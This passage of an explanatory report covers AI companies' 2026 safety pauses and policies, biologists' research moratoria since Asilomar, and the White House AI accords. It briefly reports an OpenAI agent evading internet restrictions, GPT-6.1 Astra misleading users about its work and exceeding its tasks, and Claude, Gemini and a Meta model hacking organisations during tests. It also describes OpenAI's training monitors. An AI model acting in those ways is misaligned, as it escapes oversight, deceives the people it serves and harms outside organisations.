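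Karnofsky had already made a more general defence in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He compared such policies to the first version of a software product and argued that companies should publish them early and keep revising them, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades. This is a good argument for revising tests and thresholds, but a weaker one for revising a promise to stop, because other people make decisions that depend on that promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust one another.

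### What the policies still require

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth in less than three years. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own.

The firmest duties concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

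Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. If they rely heavily on the argument that the company adds little to the risk its rivals already create, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and can wait until the day the new version takes effect to publish it. Each year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

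Anthropic reached one of the policy's most serious thresholds in November. The company counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress runs at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. In its own example, more computing and better methods normally improve a model's effective scale 9-fold in a year, so doubled progress would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold

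On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to fall short of it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the statement to investors on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage it plans to do security research, keep detailed logs of all AI development, run alignment tests and have outsiders review a risk report. It promises to delay a model this capable until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Because the leading American companies are so close in capability, Anthropic will hardly ever have such evidence.

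Outsiders have little power to enforce these commitments. Business Standard reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own framework. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the state cannot penalize it for withdrawing a commitment this way. That is why Mowshowitz, in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

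### What the companies held back in 2026

| Date | Company | What it held back | Length | Stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | No general release planned | The model's skill at finding security holes | Sales to most customers |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; no end date for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Research delays and permanent monitoring costs |
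| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Not announced in advance | An agent got round limits on internet access | A competitive cost, which OpenAI did not put in figures |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | It misled users and exceeded its instructions | An October launch |
| 30 September | Google | General release of Gemini 4 Argon | 13 days | Time to improve safeguards against misuse | About two weeks of wider sales |
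| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and alignment | Part of a lead of a few months at most |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To slow recursive self-improvement | Two weeks of faster research per model |

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview in April only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. The aim was to let them start repairing security holes at once, before attackers found the holes with a similar model.

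OpenAI's August measures went further, because they affected training as well as release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI gave the details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest grade in its framework. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

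OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity for each token and pass suspicious cases to stronger automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. On a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the computing power for the work itself for as long as the monitoring continues.

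The new measures soon failed. In September OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again, after an agent found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and put questions to a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. The first was evidently too short to secure the research systems, but OpenAI would have had less reason to stop a second time if it only wanted to look careful.

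In a separate case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs on its own, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes went beyond a task without asking. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Giving up a finished and more capable product is better evidence of restraint than a delay before training starts. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release, because customers dislike being misled, and it hopes to build later models on the same base.

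Google's restriction was the mildest. Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Google first gave it to vetted cybersecurity experts. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Kavukcuoglu announced wider access on 13 October. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, Google had always planned to start the wider release with paying customers. The 13-day restriction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary staged launch.

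Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon* reports that thousands of Google's developers were using Argon before the public could. Google says the model helped raise the number of code changes submitted by its AI agents by more than 35%. If AI now speeds up AI research, a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales but gains an advantage over rivals who cannot use it. Withholding a release therefore does little to slow AI development and may even help the company.

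Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one of these measures aimed directly at that problem. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the previous model, so during the wait it gives up only the new model's improvement over the old one. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of at least 60 days, more than four times as long.

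The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Dozens of its staff have switched to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it in January if he is not satisfied with progress.

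How much the delay will set Anthropic back is uncertain. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving the training methods, and the chips can do other work, so the company may recover some of the lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved them, but the rise does not suggest that shareholders expected the delay to do much harm.

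### The race to the top

Amodei argues for restraint by a single company on the grounds that others will copy it. He calls this the "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut back on safety to save time. In his November essay, he describes several ways this works. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Detailed reports about risk help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

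OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and California and New York then required such frameworks by law. It is hard to show that Anthropic caused these developments, since governments were also asking for safety policies in 2023 and 2024.

Rivals did not copy the more expensive kind of restraint. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

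Companies also copy one another's exceptions. By early 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals did. Each exception is reasonable alone, but together they let one careless company loosen the standards of the other three or four. Anthropic's policy does contain the reverse promise, to follow its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that competitors are doing so, but someone would have to show that they are.

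A leader's restraint has another limit. Suppose that a company is ahead of its nearest rival by L weeks and delays its next model by D weeks, while the rival carries on as before. The delay to the first model of that kind, from any company, is the smaller of the two numbers:

delay to the frontier = min(L, D)

If a company is four weeks ahead of its rival and delays by six weeks, it holds back the frontier by only four, because the rival gets there first. A delay by a company that is level with its rival or behind it does not hold back the frontier at all. A company therefore has to move fast to keep the lead that lets its restraint slow AI.

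Amodei admits that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, being ahead also speeds up the field. He also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, which makes leading less necessary. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says that at other times it does not. He argues that its strategy pushes rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

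Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that applicants to Anthropic may praise its safety practices because they think the company wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much those practices matter to applicants, but they would still have a reason to improve.

Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and at the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic, the company can make about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months before. But Amodei has argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a tenth of a year. He says Anthropic cannot provide the rest of that time alone, so he is asking for a law.

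Delaying a release also does not prevent accidents during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several besides the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model got into another company's systems after a testing firm set up its environment incorrectly, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. None of these attacks involved customers. OpenAI's August measures and Anthropic's plan to log all its AI development address this danger better than restricting a release does.

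### Evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI's dismissals

Google disclosed Gemini's attacks in September, four months after they happened and only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Companies cannot reassure one another, or anyone else, if outsiders learn about accidents this way. The main attempt to fix this is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They can read internal data and question staff instead of relying on what the company publishes. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators were the first of the three steps Amodei proposed in September.

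On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

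The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. Examiners work for the state, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei wants the law to require such access, which would remove much of this weakness.

METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome, above all that the August risk report understated the acceleration. This supports using embedded evaluators, since nobody outside the company could have discovered the understatement, and it counts against relying on a company's own reports. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment are harder to judge. If the danger is the speed of AI development, it is responsible to withhold details that rivals could use to go faster, but readers then have to take METR's word for much of the result.

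Anthropic's policy requires it to obtain an outside review whenever a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits information needed to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see nearly the full text, and they can say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it grades its own progress on safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic designed the comparison used to assess that goal and judged the result.

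Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

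The two accounts are compatible on the central facts. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information while telling METR something it needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable or the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers passed on. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that the company was not trying to shut the evaluators out altogether. But an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after one of them dealt with METR might well decide to tell its evaluators only what a manager approved. OpenAI could make staff less afraid of talking to evaluators by publishing clear rules on what they may say without asking first.

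## Research that biologists agreed to stop

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments, including some they wanted to do themselves. The experiments had harmed nobody and no law forbade them, yet laboratories complied. Biologists have since tried similar restraint, with mixed results, for the editing of human embryos, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules.

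### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the worry about it to a telephone call in June 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, warned him that the product might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the experiment.

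By 1973 the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to put genes for resistance to two antibiotics into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

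Berg's committee replied in *Science* with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that was new to them. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently and might spread among bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that the risk was only potential and that worthwhile research would be delayed.

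*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the request, though many scientists disliked it. Berg and Maxine Singer are not neutral, because they helped to organise the halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, even promised to stop experiments of the first type he had already begun.

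### Asilomar and the matching of precautions to risk

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, wanted stricter rules than most of his colleagues. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued that work could resume if scientists crippled their bacteria so that any that escaped would die.

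On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might set their rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH that year, thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next day with four or five votes against. Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among those who voted against it.

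*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Example | Laboratory precautions | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
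| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Ordinary strains until safer ones exist |
| Moderate | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters, and low air pressure so that air flows inwards | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that might create a severe danger to health or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Crippled strains that have passed rigorous tests |

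Some experiments remained off limits, including those that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs and those that grew more than ten litres of organisms that could make harmful products.

The NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. In an EK2 strain, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture has roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres would contain about 10^13. If someone spilled them all, the expected number of survivors would be

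10^13 × 10^−8 = 100,000

Crippled bacteria were therefore no substitute for a secure laboratory, especially in large experiments.

The NIH guidelines at first bound only scientists with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies then adopted them and most companies chose to follow them. In 1977 Congress considered several bills, including one that would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until its risks had been assessed, but neither chamber voted on any of them.

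### The city that held its own moratorium

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's plan for a higher-security laboratory led to two crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory, according to Cambridge Day. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) records. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

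Meanwhile a board of residents met twice a week and heard both sides. None of them did biological research, and they included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company. They agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It set up a committee to review every proposal, banned the most dangerous experiments, and allowed the city to fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. It applied to everyone in Cambridge, whoever funded the work.

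The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the biosafety committee, thinks the city's experience of oversight helped attract them. His role gives him a reason to favor that view, but companies at least found the rules tolerable.

The NIH loosened the national rules as evidence accumulated, making the first substantial cuts at the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. In 1981 it exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. By 1995, Berg and Singer write, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most were unregulated. The halt was still defensible, since nobody could have been sure of the outcome in 1974 and the delay lasted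 only seven months. But if the rules had been hard to change, they would have kept restricting scientists because of a danger that turned out to be very small.

### Why it held, and what it left out

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. The NIH funded most of the work, so a scientist who defied it could lose a career. Researchers also gain credit by publishing, and publishing results from the halted experiments would have exposed whoever did them. The halt covered only two types of experiment, so scientists had plenty of other work, and they knew that a meeting would soon be held to decide what came next. They also had only a few months to wait, which was much easier because their rivals were waiting too.

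Critics of Asilomar complain about what the organisers kept off the agenda. The organisers ruled out discussion of biological weapons on the grounds that the 1972 treaty already covered them, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. The organisers also left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate because time was short and such uses were still speculative. Limiting the agenda was sensible for a short meeting on laboratory safety, but it makes Asilomar a poor guide when people object to the research's intended use.

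The public had little say either. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that scientists could not regulate this research wisely by themselves, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns seriously. The best evidence that scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought comes from Cambridge, where residents listened for months and then let most of the research continue.

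A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public at the time, the scientists' wish to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

### Editing human embryos

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that nobody should even consider such changes without proof that they were useful and completely safe. The question became urgent after 2012, when scientists learned to use CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In March 2015 Berg, David Baltimore, CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others urged scientists not to try it on embryos meant for pregnancy. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible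 to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad social agreement. The 2025 statement on superintelligence set similar conditions, and both statements left unclear who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing put the girls at risk for very little medical benefit. Several American scientists had heard about the plan beforehand, but none made it public. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally.

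In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. They suggested that it last about five years, after which a country could go ahead if it gave public notice and consulted widely. Laboratory research could continue. No global agreement followed, but China made implanting edited embryos a crime, and the US Congress has repeatedly renewed a rule that stops regulators from considering trials that would use them. The organisers of a third summit, in 2023, called implanting edited embryos unacceptable for now, and Cobb reports that it is illegal in most countries.

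He had broken a professional norm, but it was the state that punished him, after the children were born. The norm also faces commercial pressure. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe. It says it will not start a pregnancy unless research shows it can do so safely.

### Making viruses more dangerous

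Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed experiments make a germ deadlier or more contagious. They may show scientists what to look for in nature, but they could also start a pandemic if the germ escaped. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and they later extended the halt to about a year. They then resumed the work, although critics still thought it was too dangerous.

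In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The NIH exempted some projects and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a review for research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic germ. The pause gave officials time to write the review procedure, but it did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk.

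President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025. About 40 projects have stopped, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). The United States Government (2026) approved a permanent policy on 20 July and published it on 28 July. The policy bars federal money for research that makes a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist drugs, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects. A scientist who fails to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed rules, due by mid-January 2027, and the new reviews are in place.

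Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, told *Science* that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology complains that the definitions are broad and the penalties high. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, replies that experts described the seven categories in 2004. The list is therefore not new, but scientists still need to know whether the policy covers a particular experiment. Tuberculosis is also an odd disease to begin with, because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

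The policy also has large gaps. The government acknowledges that it cannot stop privately funded research without a new law, although universities with federal grants must report such work. Designing a dangerous germ entirely on a computer is still allowed, unless the work involves a country or organisation on a government list.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but some scientists hoped to, partly out of curiosity and partly because such cells might produce useful drugs.

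In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had shared that goal, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Two of them explain in Think Global Health that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that kill ordinary bacteria would have the same difficulty. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants. Scientists could design them to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could remove this safeguard. The group thought scientists might be able to build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

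Some experts find the warning too confident. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports one member's objection that it doesn't adequately address how the immune system might adapt and which drugs might work. Nobody can test the worst predictions without making a mirror organism. But the case for stopping holds even if those predictions are unlikely, because scientists would give up little. They can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Wain-Hobson reports in *More tedium to call out* that even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, microbiologists who have defended gain-of-function research, reject making mirror organisms.

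By spring 2025, the two scientists knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, had been one of four leaders of a large US government grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Nearly 100 people at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar backed a call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would be safe. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The American policy of July 2026 goes furthest, barring federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

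None of this stops researchers from developing the components of a mirror cell. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built some of the basic components, BBC Science Focus reports. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and their methods might also work for a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which of this work to restrict. One proposal is for companies that sell custom DNA and RNA to screen their customers' orders, which would make a secret project harder even for someone who rejected the scientists' agreement.

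### When one person or a large profit can end a halt

Suppose that n laboratories are able to do a forbidden experiment and each has an independent chance q of doing it in a given year. The chance that the halt survives the year is

(1 − q)^n

If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of breaking a voluntary halt, the probability that the halt will hold is about 90% with ten laboratories but only 37% with a hundred. Voluntary halts therefore work best while a technology is difficult to use. They weaken as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the methods, even if each person remains just as responsible.

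How much this matters depends on how much harm a single violation can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and China could punish him and discourage imitators. Punishing someone who had released a mirror bacterium would be useless if nobody could remove it from the environment. Experts can make such a project harder by refusing to join, fund or publish it, but they cannot stop a determined person who has the skills and money. The scientists who warned about mirror life accept this, and want governments to turn their restraint into lasting policy.

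Profit can also give a firm good reasons to break a halt openly. Mint attributes the success of the mirror-life halt to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into it, the community was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to stop. It argues that all five were necessary, but one successful halt cannot prove that, and in 1974 scientists stopped despite disagreeing sharply about the danger. Still, the absence of commercial money probably helped in both cases.

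Frontier AI has few developers, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if others did. The other conditions for restraint are much less favourable. Investors have committed enormous sums, governments want to win, and no single funder can cut off a company that carries on. A company can also profit from a model without publishing how it made it, so it does not need the openness that made cheating difficult for biologists in 1974. Cambridge's biotechnology companies accepted strict rules because they could still develop and sell their products. Biologists did not voluntarily give up a business that was already making money in any of these cases.

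## The White House accord and the attempt to turn pledges into law

AI companies were already selling their products when the US government first asked them for promises, unlike the biologists of 1974. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. Congress had still passed no such law by September 2026, when President Trump obtained a second set of promises.

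### What became of the 2023 commitments

The companies had promised to test their models before release, partly with outside help, and to share what they learned about risks. They had also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they had promised to study AI's harms to society and its uses in fields such as medicine.

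A year later *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies what they had done. It found better testing and more watermarks, but little that would let outsiders hold a company to its commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies against a detailed checklist based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

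These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about it. The 11 companies that scored zero therefore did not necessarily neglect security. But it is a serious defect in a public promise that nobody outside the companies could tell which ones were careful.

In October 2023, Biden made one part of the accord compulsory by ordering developers to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

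### The accord of September 2026

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. The details were confidential, and in September a group of advocacy organisations asked him to publish them, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which instead leaves the checking to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

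The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

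| Commitment | Date set on 3 December | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models in training and in use for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The internal team |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 | The outside auditor and the board committee |
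| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The board committee |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Nobody named |
| Regular meetings of the signatories to set standards | None | Nobody named |

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. Existing law might apply to a signatory that lied about its controls, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers, but it would not apply to one that was honest but did too little. The signatories accept only that turning the accord's steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

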